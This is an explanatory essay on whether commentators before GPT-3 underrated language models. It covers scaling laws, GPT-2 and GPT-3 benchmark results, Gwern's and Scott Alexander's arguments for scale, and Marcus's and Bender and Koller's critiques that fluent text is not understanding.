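# Did observers before GPT-3 underestimate language models, and how were those who warned about AI seen?

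## Language models up to GPT-3, and three ways to underestimate them

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text, which also lets it write text. In February 2019 OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2, and in May 2020 it described a much larger one, GPT-3. Some people saw the models as the start of general-purpose machine ability, some saw fluent text with no understanding behind it, and some thought OpenAI's public warnings about its models were publicity. Whether the doubters underestimated the models depends on what they doubted.

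### Predicting the next word

Given the unfinished sentence "She put the kettle on to make some", a language model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next: perhaps 0.7 for "tea", 0.15 for "coffee", 0.01 for "soup" and almost zero for "gravel" (the numbers are invented). During training, the input comes from real text, so the next word is known. If that word is "tea", the training procedure adjusts the model so that it would now give "tea" slightly more than 0.7. Training repeats this over billions of words. To write, the model picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the step on the longer text.

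In practice the pieces are tokens, which are often shorter than a word. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text x, made of tokens s₁ to sₙ, as a product:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". A program that can estimate each factor can therefore assign a probability to any text, including a question followed by its answer, or an English sentence followed by its French translation. Ordinary web pages contain plenty of these. Radford and colleagues found one in their training text, in which a man complains about the word "perfume" and says he prefers the French "parfum". Predicting "parfum" well requires knowing a little French. They speculated that a large enough model would learn many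 tasks this way, because doing so improves its predictions.

"Large enough" covers a model's parameters, its training text and the computation used to train it. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The training text is the material the model learns to predict. Computation is the arithmetic that training takes, which researchers often measure in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a thousand trillion operations a second. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that a version of the model with about 3 billion parameters took roughly 50 petaflop/s-days to train. All versions trained on the same number of tokens, so if computation grows in proportion to parameters, the full model took something like 3,000.

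Together these three amounts make up a model's scale. By 2020 researchers had begun to fit formulas, called scaling laws, for how prediction error falls as scale grows. One measure of this error is perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text for such tests, Radford and colleagues got 65.9 from a model with 117 million parameters, 47.3 with 345 million, 40.3 with 762 million and 35.8 with the full 1.5 billion of GPT-2. GPT-3 reached 20.5. Perplexity fell steadily, but you can't tell from the scores which tasks a model at 20 can do that a model at 36 can't, and much of the later disagreement was about this.

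### From GPT to GPT-3

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training text | How people gave it a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | June 2018 | about 117 million | over 7,000 unpublished books | further training for each task |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB from about 8 million web pages | wording in the input |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 570 GB of filtered web text, plus other web pages, books and Wikipedia | wording and worked examples in the input |

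The last column matters at least as much as the sizes. The first GPT learned to predict text only as preparation for other tasks. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained the model on books, added a small output layer, and then trained it again on labelled examples of each task. The resulting models beat the previous best results on 9 of the 12 tasks studied. But they were specialised programs built from the same pretrained model, which gave observers little reason to talk about general ability.

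GPT-2 had no second round of training, so the researchers tested it by putting the task into the input and looking at how the model continued the text. On a reading test with conversational questions it scored 55 out of 100, which matched or beat three of four comparison systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. On another question-answering test it scored only 4%. OpenAI's public announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), acknowledged that getting a good sample took a few tries, that the model sometimes described fires burning under water, and that even on familiar subjects such as Brexit only about half of the samples were reasonable. OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse, so most outsiders could judge it only from a smaller version and from samples that OpenAI had picked by hand.

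GPT-3 kept nearly the same design at more than a hundred times the size. What changed was mostly how people could use it. In few-shot prompting, the user shows the model a few worked examples in its input, with no further training. A prompt might look like this:

> lemon → citron
> bridge → pont
> winter →

The prompt doesn't mention French or translation, but a model that predicts text well should continue with "hiver" because that fits the pattern of the list. The model's parameters don't change, and the next user starts afresh. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could take in at once. They also tested it with one example (one-shot) and with only an instruction (zero-shot).

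The examples made a large difference on LAMBADA, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions used to compare models) in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. People get over 95% of these right. GPT-2 got 53%, and most of its wrong answers were words that could continue the sentence but not end it. Adding a filter to rule out such words raised its score to 63%. GPT-3 scored 76% with no examples and 86% with several, since the examples showed that the answer had to be a single closing word. But a single example lowered its score to 73%, and in the smallest version of GPT-3, with 125 million parameters, the few-shot format lowered the score by almost 20%. Anyone who had tried the technique only on that smallest model would have had good reason to drop it.

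*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, described this few-shot ability as mostly absent in GPT-2. (It also dates GPT-3 to July 2020. The paper came out in May, and that is the date that counts when deciding who spoke before GPT-3 and who spoke after.)

GPT-3's results were mixed, and in the summer of 2020 both sceptics and enthusiasts could find support in the paper. The model answered 71% of the questions correctly in one trivia benchmark, better than systems trained specially for it, but only 30% in a benchmark of questions about fine details in Wikipedia, where a specially trained system got 37%. It chose the sensible ending to a short story or a set of instructions 79% of the time, in a benchmark where people get nearly 96%. It also did poorly on some tests of whether one statement follows from another. A bug in the researchers' filter had let some test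 questions into the training text, including a sizeable minority of LAMBADA, but Brown and colleagues found that this made little difference on most benchmarks. They left open the large question of whether a model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or only recognises one that was in its training text. People who agreed on every score in the paper could still disagree about that.

### Who the observers were

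"Observers" here covers at least five groups. Language researchers build programs that process language and write the tests used to evaluate them. Machine-learning researchers of all specialities answered surveys about when machines would reach specified milestones. Forecasters gave probabilities and dates for such milestones, and some had a measured record of being right. Journalists reported on the models for the public. AI safety advocates publicly argue that advanced AI could do severe harm and call for precautions.

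One person can fill several of these roles. Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever all signed the GPT-2 technical paper, the GPT-2 announcement and the GPT-3 paper. The announcement warned of fake news, impersonation and automated spam, and asked governments to monitor more closely what such systems could do. In this case, the people who warned about the models also built them and expected the most from making them larger. Any account in which outsiders gave the warnings and insiders dismissed them has to explain this case.

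Members of the same group also held different opinions. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an account of a discussion about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities had come merely from a larger model and more text. Several, though not all, expected the trend to continue in models much larger than GPT-3, but they had already seen GPT-3's results. Any claim about what observers thought of language models should therefore specify which observers and which month. Someone judging GPT-2 in March 2019, for example, had seen no convincing few-shot results, because hardly any existed.

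### Three errors

"Underestimate" can mean three different mistakes, and the evidence that would expose one of them may have no bearing on another.

An error of degree is a forecast of too low a score or too late a date. The forecaster expects models to improve at the task but underestimates how fast. This is the easiest mistake to establish, if the forecast was written down and is specific enough to check.

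An error of kind is to deny that this method would ever produce some ability. The GPT-3 paper contains a possible example. Some language researchers had noted that doubling model size between two recent systems raised the LAMBADA score by only 1.5%, and they concluded that adding ever more hardware and data was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the previous best score by 18 points. The critics were wrong within months if they meant the path to higher LAMBADA scores. But they may have meant the path to understanding language, and no LAMBADA score can settle whether they were right about that.

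Errors of kind are also hard to judge because the training method has changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's 2026 flagship model, credits reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results) alongside the earlier stage of learning to predict text. What Astra does doesn't clearly refute a 2019 claim that next-word prediction alone would never lead to advanced mathematics, but it is much stronger evidence against a claim that nothing built on top of a language model would ever get there. Old statements are often too short to tell which claim the writer meant.

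An error of importance is misjudging how much an ability would matter once it existed. OpenAI expected GPT-2's successors to bring writing assistants, better dialogue programs and cheaper disinformation. A reader in 2019 could have believed all of this and still thought it unimportant. This error is the hardest to score because importance has no agreed unit. Anyone who expected far more harm than followed also misjudged importance.

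An invented case shows that someone can make one of these errors without the others. Marta, a newspaper's technology editor, reads about GPT-3 in June 2020. She thinks that larger models of this sort will one day do research mathematics, and that universities will then have to change a great deal. She predicts this will happen in 2045. Her date is a large error of degree, but she has neither denied the ability nor played down its importance. Her colleague Tom says 2026 but thinks it will matter about as much as chess computers did. Tom's forecast would look much better than Marta's if we compared only the dates, but it's not obvious that he was better prepared for what came.

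### What models can do in late 2026

Mathematics is a convenient measure of progress because the answers are right or wrong. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recalls that in 2021 researchers at OpenAI were thrilled when a model scored 55% on a test of basic word problems, on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems, is harder. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current guide from Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, estimates that a typical problem would take a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest several days. Tier 4, the most difficult part, was written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each condensed some weeks of their own research into one question that a computer can mark.

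When FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, and Epoch AI suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. This was an error of degree, made five years after GPT-3 by people who measure AI progress for a living. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet also known as QbitAI, reported on 12 September that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. The problem's author, the mathematician Jay Pantone, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution came close to his own.

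OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which would match 40 correct answers on the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it. In the same month, Astra solved only 2 of 68 problems in a newer set of open mathematical problems that requires complete, machine-checked proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a broad range of new results on open problems from a model that the company uses internally.

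## The view that observers underrated scale

Astra's results in mathematics fit the view, held by some people in 2019 and 2020, that most observers expected too little from scale. These people believed the scaling hypothesis, which says that simple learning methods produce more and more general ability as models, training text and computation grow. They also thought that other researchers could have noticed this before GPT-3 and mostly didn't. Astra is good evidence for the hypothesis, even allowing for the reinforcement learning that OpenAI has added since. But what a sensible person should have expected in 2019 depends on the evidence available then, and we have to check what the hypothesis's supporters wrote to see whether they expected such results themselves.

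### Two arguments from February 2019

OpenAI stated the hypothesis in its GPT-2 announcement. Since tasks such as translation are special cases of predicting text, OpenAI wrote, "we can expect performance to increase further with more compute and data". There was already some evidence for this, because GPT-2 was largely a bigger GPT and had set records on several tests. GPT-2 scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a solver can work out what a pronoun refers to when the grammar leaves it open. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score more than 92%. OpenAI's prediction did not specify how much performance would increase or when.

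Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, made the longer argument the same month in *GPT-2 as step toward general intelligence*. A machine-learning researcher had written to him that GPT-2 was just a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that returned a jumble of text from the internet. Alexander accepted the description but replied that people do the same thing, only more finely. He asked readers to imagine plagiarists of increasing skill (SSC Podcast, 2019). The least skilled copies a sentence about mitochondria word for word. A better one changes some words, and a still better one restructures the sentence. The best keeps only the concept and expresses it in new words, which nobody calls plagiarism. If copying turns into understanding by such small steps, the fact that a program copies patterns doesn't prove that it will never understand anything.

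Alexander also noted that GPT-2 had skills nobody had taught it, such as counting from one to five, matching a word to its acronym and writing poetry. These were all by-products of predicting words, and he thought reasoning might arise the same way. He imagined giving the prompt P ≠ NP to a text predictor with nearly infinite training text and computation. P ≠ NP is an unproved claim in computer science (roughly, that some problems have answers that are quick to check but not quick to find). The training text would contain many proofs, and he suggested that the simplest way to predict the next step of any proof really well is probably to model mathematics itself, or a mathematician's brain. Such a program, while still a pattern matcher, could write out a proof of P ≠ NP one predicted step at a time.

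This has held up well, as systems built on language models now produce new results on open mathematical problems. But it gave readers little reason to expect anything in particular from the next model, because the thought experiment depends mostly on infinite resources. A program with unlimited text and computation could do many things that no practical program ever will.

### The scaling law of January 2020

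Eleven months later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) quantified the hypothesis in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text and measured each model's loss. The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 and "soup" a probability of 0.01, its loss is 0.36 if the next word is "tea" and 4.6 if it is "soup". The model's overall loss is the average over a long test text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that average.

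For models with plenty of training text, they found that the loss L depends on the number of parameters N (leaving out those that only encode tokens and positions) like this:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

So the loss is proportional to N to the power of −0.076. Doubling the size of a model multiplies its loss by 2^−0.076, which is 0.95, a cut of 5%. For the sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3 the formula gives:

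- 1.5 billion parameters: 58,667^0.076 ≈ 2.30
- 175 billion parameters: 503^0.076 ≈ 1.60

The predicted loss falls by 30%. In perplexity, that is a fall from about 10 to about 5.

The formula applies to models trained until they stop improving. Kaplan and colleagues advised against training for that long, because a fixed amount of computation produces a better model when it is used to train a very large one and stop early. OpenAI followed that advice when it trained GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues' formula relating loss to computation gives a loss of about 1.76 for the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to train GPT-3. When Brown and colleagues checked the trend on their own models in May, it had continued over a further factor of about 100 with only small deviations.

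The shape of the network hardly mattered. A version with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. This counted against the view that progress depended mainly on cleverer designs. It also made it easier to decide where to spend money. With ten times the computation, the formulas recommend a model about five times as large and only about twice the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this recommendation to the development of large models such as GPT-3.

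The law lacked an explanation, and according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why loss follows a power law. In 2022, other researchers revised the advice on how to split the compute budget. A reader in January 2020 therefore had a very regular curve but no theory of where it would end. Kaplan and colleagues noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Still, the curve had held over about six orders of magnitude in model size, and for GPT-3 it had to hold for two more, so anyone who expected it to fail right away needed a specific reason.

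### What a lower loss buys

Like the perplexity scores, a predicted loss does not show which skills a model will have, because it is an average over all tokens, and arithmetic and logical arguments make up a tiny part of ordinary text. A model could learn to add three-digit numbers with almost no change in its loss, or lower its loss by memorising more names and dates without reasoning any better.

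Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, tried to fill this gap in 2020 with *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which described what a model has to learn as its error, measured in bits per character, falls. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, and learning words and punctuation to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model has learned which words go together and its sentences begin to make sense. Further gains are smaller and harder to achieve. By Gwern's estimate, a model that has to guess whether to call Janelle "he" or "she" scores less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always gets this right, yet any reader would notice the mistake.

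People predict text with a loss of about 0.7 bits per character. A model learns the easy patterns long before it reaches that level, so Gwern argued that closing the remaining gap must require skills like understanding cause and effect, keeping track of who is dead, and guessing what other people intend. The last small improvements in loss would then be the most valuable.

He also wrote that this argument had never convinced him, because it might take more text than exists, or impossibly large models, or a model might go on absorbing facts forever without starting to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him because it showed large gains at a price a company could pay. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a sceptical essay on the forum LessWrong, identifies the same weak point. If most of what people mean by general intelligence comes only with the last small reduction in loss, a falling loss curve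 can't show whether any affordable model will get there. According to the essay, enthusiasts answered that a feasible increase in scale had already worked once, since GPT-3 is meaningfully smarter than GPT-2. That answer is reasonable, but nobody could have given it before GPT-3 came out in May 2020.

Gwern mixed units when he wrote that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The first figure is in bits, while the second uses natural logarithms, as Kaplan and colleagues do. With natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss is 2.30, so the loss fell by about 25%. If anything, this supports his argument that small reductions in loss can bring large gains in ability. It also makes loss look like a poorer guide to what a model can do.

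### GPT-3's abilities by size

Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, and gave each the same tests. The arithmetic results became the most famous. A typical question, which followed some worked examples, was "What is 48 plus 76?" The six smallest versions, up to 6.7 billion parameters, got less than 20% of two-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got more than half right. The full model got all of them right, along with over 80% of three-digit additions and subtractions, and sometimes succeeded with four and five digits.

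To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, the researchers searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17, and for 2,000 subtractions and found 2. They also noticed that its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, and took this as a sign that it was really calculating. The carrying errors are less convincing evidence, because a program that had memorised only single-digit sums would make them too. However, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, which such a program couldn't do.

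A few other tests showed a similar pattern. ANLI asks whether one statement follows from another, using questions chosen because language models tend to get them wrong. All the smaller versions scored at chance, but on the third round the full model closed almost half the gap between chance and the best existing system. On analogy questions from an old American college entrance exam, the full model scored 65%, compared with 57% for the average applicant, and beat the 13-billion-parameter version by more than 10 points.

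However, scores rose smoothly with size on most tasks, including trivia. Size also wasn't the only factor. On LAMBADA, a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters and some examples in its prompt beat the previous record holder, which had 17 billion.

Someone who tested the six smallest versions of GPT-3 on addition and extrapolated from the results would have predicted that the full model would fail. The scaling law would have given them a good estimate of the full model's loss, but would not have shown that it could add. Researchers disagree about whether gains like this are really abrupt.

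GPT-3 also did badly on tasks that look no harder than the ones it did well on:

| Test | What it asks | Best specially trained system | GPT-3 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | physical common sense | 79.4 | 82.8 |
| CoQA | questions in a conversation about a text | 90.7 | 85.0 |
| RACE (high school) | English exam questions | 90.0 | 46.8 |
| QuAC | a teacher and student discussing a text | 74.4 | 44.3 |
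| DROP | counting and sums based on a passage | 89.1 | 36.5 |
| WiC | whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 76.1 | 49.4 |

WiC tests whether a model can tell if two sentences use a word in the same sense, and guessing gives a score of 50. Brown and colleagues tried several ways of phrasing the task, and none worked well. They also flagged the PIQA result because the training text may have contained some of the questions. So a doubter in June 2020 could point out that GPT-3 had been trained on hundreds of billions of words and still failed at WiC. Those who believed in scale could reply that GPT-3's scores had mostly risen with size, and that nobody had yet tried anything larger.

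### Gwern's charge against researchers

Gwern thought the main lesson of GPT-3 was that AI researchers "have no coherent model of how AI progress happens". He said they couldn't explain why GPT-3 had been possible or which future achievement ought to alarm them, and that they learned nothing when their predictions failed. He concluded that their reassurances about AI risk were worthless, because they would give the same ones whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. He asked those still certain that general machine intelligence was decades away whether they had predicted abilities like GPT-3's in writing, and what specific task and what number would change their minds.

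His best evidence is that two rival laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, had the hardware, money and people to build a GPT-3 but hadn't built one. By his account, DeepMind expected to find the right algorithms one at a time, roughly as if reconstructing a brain part by part. On 26 October 2020, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, he noted that no other comparable model had passed 17 billion parameters. It's hard to see why these laboratories would have waited if they had believed in the scaling hypothesis.

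Gwern's charge that researchers would say the same things regardless of the truth is much less secure. It concerns the motives of a large group, and Gwern supports it mostly by describing a tone of voice.

Some real people do fit part of his description. Soon after GPT-3 came out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Is this blog obsolete?* that it was an amusing toy and also the start of something that would change the world. Another computer scientist, Ernest Davis, replied in the comments that he saw "no reason whatever" to believe this. He thought that until outsiders could experiment with GPT-3, people should assume it had the limitations that Gary Marcus had described in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, perhaps slightly reduced. This was sensible advice about a product that few people could test, but six years later it looks like a poor forecast. Davis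 had already seen the results in the GPT-3 paper, so he is a better example of someone who underrated scale than anyone who doubted GPT-2.

Some doubters conceded that they might have underestimated language models. *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* questions whether transformers, the type of network GPT-3 uses, are the right method for general intelligence. Its author nevertheless admits that they do amazing things, some of which he "probably wouldn't have expected" if he hadn't already known about them.

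### What the believers had predicted

Gwern's questions apply equally to his own side, and he partly answered them. When he considered whether anyone had predicted, with numbers, that this would happen where it did, he wrote, "Not that I know of."

The most forceful advocate of this view underrated scale himself. He had expected a model closer to 100 billion parameters. Judging by the results of several models up to 17 billion, he had also thought that the curves were starting to bend and that going much beyond 100 billion might be hard to justify. After GPT-3 appeared, he misjudged its consequences too, writing that it was unlikely to make many organisations change their approach to research, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Further down he asked whether it would start one after all, with models a hundred times larger that could also handle images and video. A note from October 2025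 gives the answer as "Roughly, yes."

The oldest dated forecast he could cite came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1998 expected computers comparable to a human brain to become affordable in the 2020s. That forecast was impressive, but it was about the price of computing rather than text prediction.

Kaplan and colleagues made a prediction that anyone could check, and it held up, but it covered only loss. All ten of them later co-authored the GPT-3 paper. Their success shows that a group inside OpenAI had a working model of progress in early 2020, at least for loss. It is also evidence that outsiders who read the paper and ignored it underrated scale, though only four months passed before GPT-3 appeared.

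At least one amateur forecast was good. On 21 March 2019 a commenter on LessWrong guessed that GPT-3 would appear in 2020, with between 100 billion and a trillion parameters and about 400 GB of training text, all of which was right or close. The commenter also wrongly expected GPT-3 to work with pictures as well as text, at about 70% of human performance, and OpenAI to keep it quiet until 2021. With many people guessing, somebody was likely to get the size right, so a single success is weak evidence about how predictable GPT-3 was.

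More typical is *Implications of GPT-2*, a LessWrong discussion that began after GPT-2's release. The person who opened it wouldn't have been surprised if a later version could play the human side of a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, but gave no date. A doubter made a numerical prediction that GPT-2 would be wrong at least one time in five when asked for the median of a list such as [9, 2, 1, 6, 8]. After GPT-3 appeared, another participant cited its arithmetic scores and accused the doubter of moving the goalposts. The two then argued about whether adding different numbers counts as the same problem with different labels.

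Systematic forecasts of what language models could do began only after the GPT-3 paper provided data to extrapolate from. *Predictions for GPT-N* took the trend across the eight model sizes on each of the paper's 63 benchmarks and extended it, mostly by eye. Before May 2020, believers in scale had one tested formula for loss and some correct hunches, but neither they nor the researchers Gwern attacked had a method for working out what a model with 175 billion parameters would be able to do.

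### What AI safety advocates expected

Some of the people who warned about AI have a better claim than others to have foreseen language models. Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who both helped build GPT-2 and signed the warning about it, have the best claim. Gwern names them among the few who believed in this line of research when the rest of the field dismissed it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued since long before GPT-2 that advanced AI could kill everyone, seems to have been surprised by the GPT models. Scene Wiki's *GPT*, an index to Alexander's later blog, describes him as seeing them "as appearing with surprising suddenness". This is somebody else's short summary, apparently drawn from an April 2022 post about Yudkowsky's disagreement with Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, over whether AI would advance gradually or in jumps. Yudkowsky expected jumps, so the remark is partly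 an admission that he was surprised and partly an argument for his theory.

By then he took the models seriously. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* reports that he said privately that a future GPT plus "a few other things" could lead to AI that threatens human existence. This report is also second-hand and dates from after GPT-3, so it can't show that he expected anything like this in 2019.

The LessWrong discussion of GPT-2 is better evidence for that period, because its participants wrote down their thoughts at the time and many of them cared about AI safety. The opening post describes GPT-2 as a possible route to superintelligence that doesn't automatically lead to "utility maximizers", machines that choose whatever action best serves a fixed goal, and that doesn't look like "AI services", a collection of separate programs that each do one job. Both were standard pictures of advanced AI among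 people who worried about it, but GPT-2 continued whatever text it was given. Another participant repeatedly warned that training might produce a system with a goal of its own, and someone replied that this was imagining ghosts in the machine. Although both participants were worried about AI, neither had much idea what the next model would do.

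## The view that fluent text was mistaken for understanding

In 2020, Ernest Davis advised people to assume that GPT-3 shared GPT-2's limitations. He took the list of limitations from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had founded two AI companies. Marcus and other critics agreed that language models wrote fluently but denied that the models knew what they were writing about. Some of their claims were about what the models could do, and these have since been tested against later models. It's much less clear that better performance could refute their claims about what the models are.

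### Marcus's tests of GPT-2

In his January 2020 essay for The Gradient, Marcus treated GPT-2 as an experiment on the old question of how much of the mind is innate. Nativists, including Noam Chomsky and Marcus, think minds start with built-in structure, such as a grammar or a notion of objects that persist over time. Empiricists, in the tradition of John Locke, think experience supplies nearly everything. GPT-2 started with no grammar and no concept of space, time or objects, and learned from 40 GB of text. Marcus reasoned that if experience were enough, GPT-2 ought to show it.

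Marcus first acknowledged that GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences, stayed on topic and coped with typing errors. When a prompt said that the writer had grown up in Athens and stopped before naming the language the writer spoke fluently, GPT-2 supplied "Greek". It also gave the right languages for Rome and Shanghai. Marcus then tried five smaller places, and GPT-2 gave the expected language only for the Spanish city of Figueres. He also ran a prompt three times about a man from Delphi, which the prompt described as a place in Greece. GPT-2 gave the man's most likely language as Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic".

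Other prompts described simple situations. In one, someone put two trophies on a table and then added another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. After a prompt saying that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield, it wrote that "he didn't even know that Susan was a ghost until tonight". GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark that Marcus had presented the month before.

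Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had told The New Yorker that predicting the next word perfectly would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus replied that people often understand words they didn't predict. Shakespeare's audience may have been surprised when he compared someone to a summer's day, but they could still follow him. For Marcus, understanding the sentence about trophies on a table means working out what happened to them. GPT-2 had learned that a number should come next, but it hadn't tracked how many trophies there were. Marcus compared GPT-2 to ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that matched keywords and still made some users feel that it understood them.

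The Shakespeare example shows that people can understand without predicting. It doesn't refute Sutskever's claim that perfect prediction implies understanding. A program that always predicts the right number of trophies has to keep count somehow, so when GPT-2 answered five, it failed at prediction as well as understanding. Marcus's tests were good evidence about GPT-2, but they didn't show whether a better predictor would keep count.

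His conclusion was more cautious than his comparison with ELIZA. He wrote that the experiment had failed "so far" and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. A month later, *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) proposed combining machine learning with explicit knowledge, reasoning and internal models of the world.

### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued from the training data rather than from test results. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller works on language technology at Saarland University. They use "form" for any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, and "meaning" for the relation between form and something outside language:

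M ⊆ E × I

Here M is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention that a speaker can use it to convey. Someone who hears "Open the window!" understands it by working out from the words (e) that the speaker wants a real window opened (i). A language model's training data contain only the expressions, and Bender and Koller concluded that no number of them would be enough for a model to learn which intentions they convey.

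They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is excellent at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then he cuts the cable and answers A himself.

A doesn't notice the deception while they chat about daily life. When she sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out, the octopus can't build one because he doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. He replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in similar conversations, and A takes this as a real answer. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. To answer, the octopus would need to know what sticks and bears are, so the deception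 fails.

As a second example, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without ever showing it a program running, and then asking it to execute one. They admit that this is unfair, because nothing in the training data shows what running a program does. They think English text alone likewise doesn't show a model how language relates to the world.

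Colleagues had objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if a human had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. I find this reply hard to reconcile with how language models learn, since a model has to predict the tests along with the rest of its training text. Ordinary writing also contains many worked sums and questions with answers, and if these count as more than form, the argument applies much less widely.

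Another step in the octopus argument looks weak in hindsight. "Climbing towards NLU" considers the objection that, with enough text, the octopus might keep answering sensibly without understanding. It replies that people constantly have new things to say, so he would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That assumes he can't work out replies to messages he has never seen. GPT-3 could work out new answers at least in arithmetic, since most of the sums it got right did not appear in its training text.

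Bender and Koller also tried their examples on GPT-2. One of its five answers to the plea about the bear was to punch it with a stick and run to the store. Another was to place the sticks overhead, which would stop the heart and take away all fear. They then had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times and got seven, six, ten, five and a conversation that never gave the sum. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they argued, "any pure LM", one trained only to predict text.

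Marcus and Bender, though often grouped together, disagree about what text can teach. Marcus called it absurd to excuse GPT-2 on the grounds that it had never seen images, since readers understand a six-word story about unworn baby shoes without any pictures. Bender and Koller could answer that those readers already know what shoes and babies are. Marcus thought GPT-2 mainly lacked built-in structure, while Bender and Koller thought it mainly lacked contact with the world that language is about.

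In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth author gave this kind of criticism its most famous name, "stochastic parrots". A stochastic parrot strings words together according to how likely they are, without reference to what they mean. Much of their paper was about other problems with ever larger models, such as energy use and prejudice in the training text, which would matter even if the models understood every word.

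### Which claims a better model could refute

| Claim | What it is about | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 can't keep track of quantities, places and people (Marcus) | one model's behaviour | correct for GPT-2 |
| No pure language model can work out three plus five (Bender and Koller) | the behaviour of all such models | GPT-3 refuted it |
| A system trained only on form will fail a sensitive enough test (Bender and Koller) | behaviour, but with no test or date | a model can fail, but no pass is final |
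| Predicting words is not the same as understanding them (Marcus) | what the models are | depends on the definition of understanding |
| Form alone cannot teach meaning (Bender and Koller) | what training can produce | depends on the definitions of form and meaning |

Bender and Koller's claim about arithmetic was already out of date when they presented their paper in July 2020, since GPT-3 could add and had been trained only to predict text. They were clearly wrong about what kind of ability a model could gain from that training.

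*To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), an essay on the debate, reports that when Gwern ran Bender and Koller's prompts through GPT-3, it got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about the bear. Bender replied that the octopus was meant to show what is missing from a model's input, and that it didn't matter in which situations the octopus could fool A. Koller still held that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose a system that had learned only from form. Bender and Koller did expect a visible failure, unlike John Searle, whose Chinese Room imagines a machine that answers perfectly without understanding. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so whenever a model passes a test, anyone can propose a longer one.

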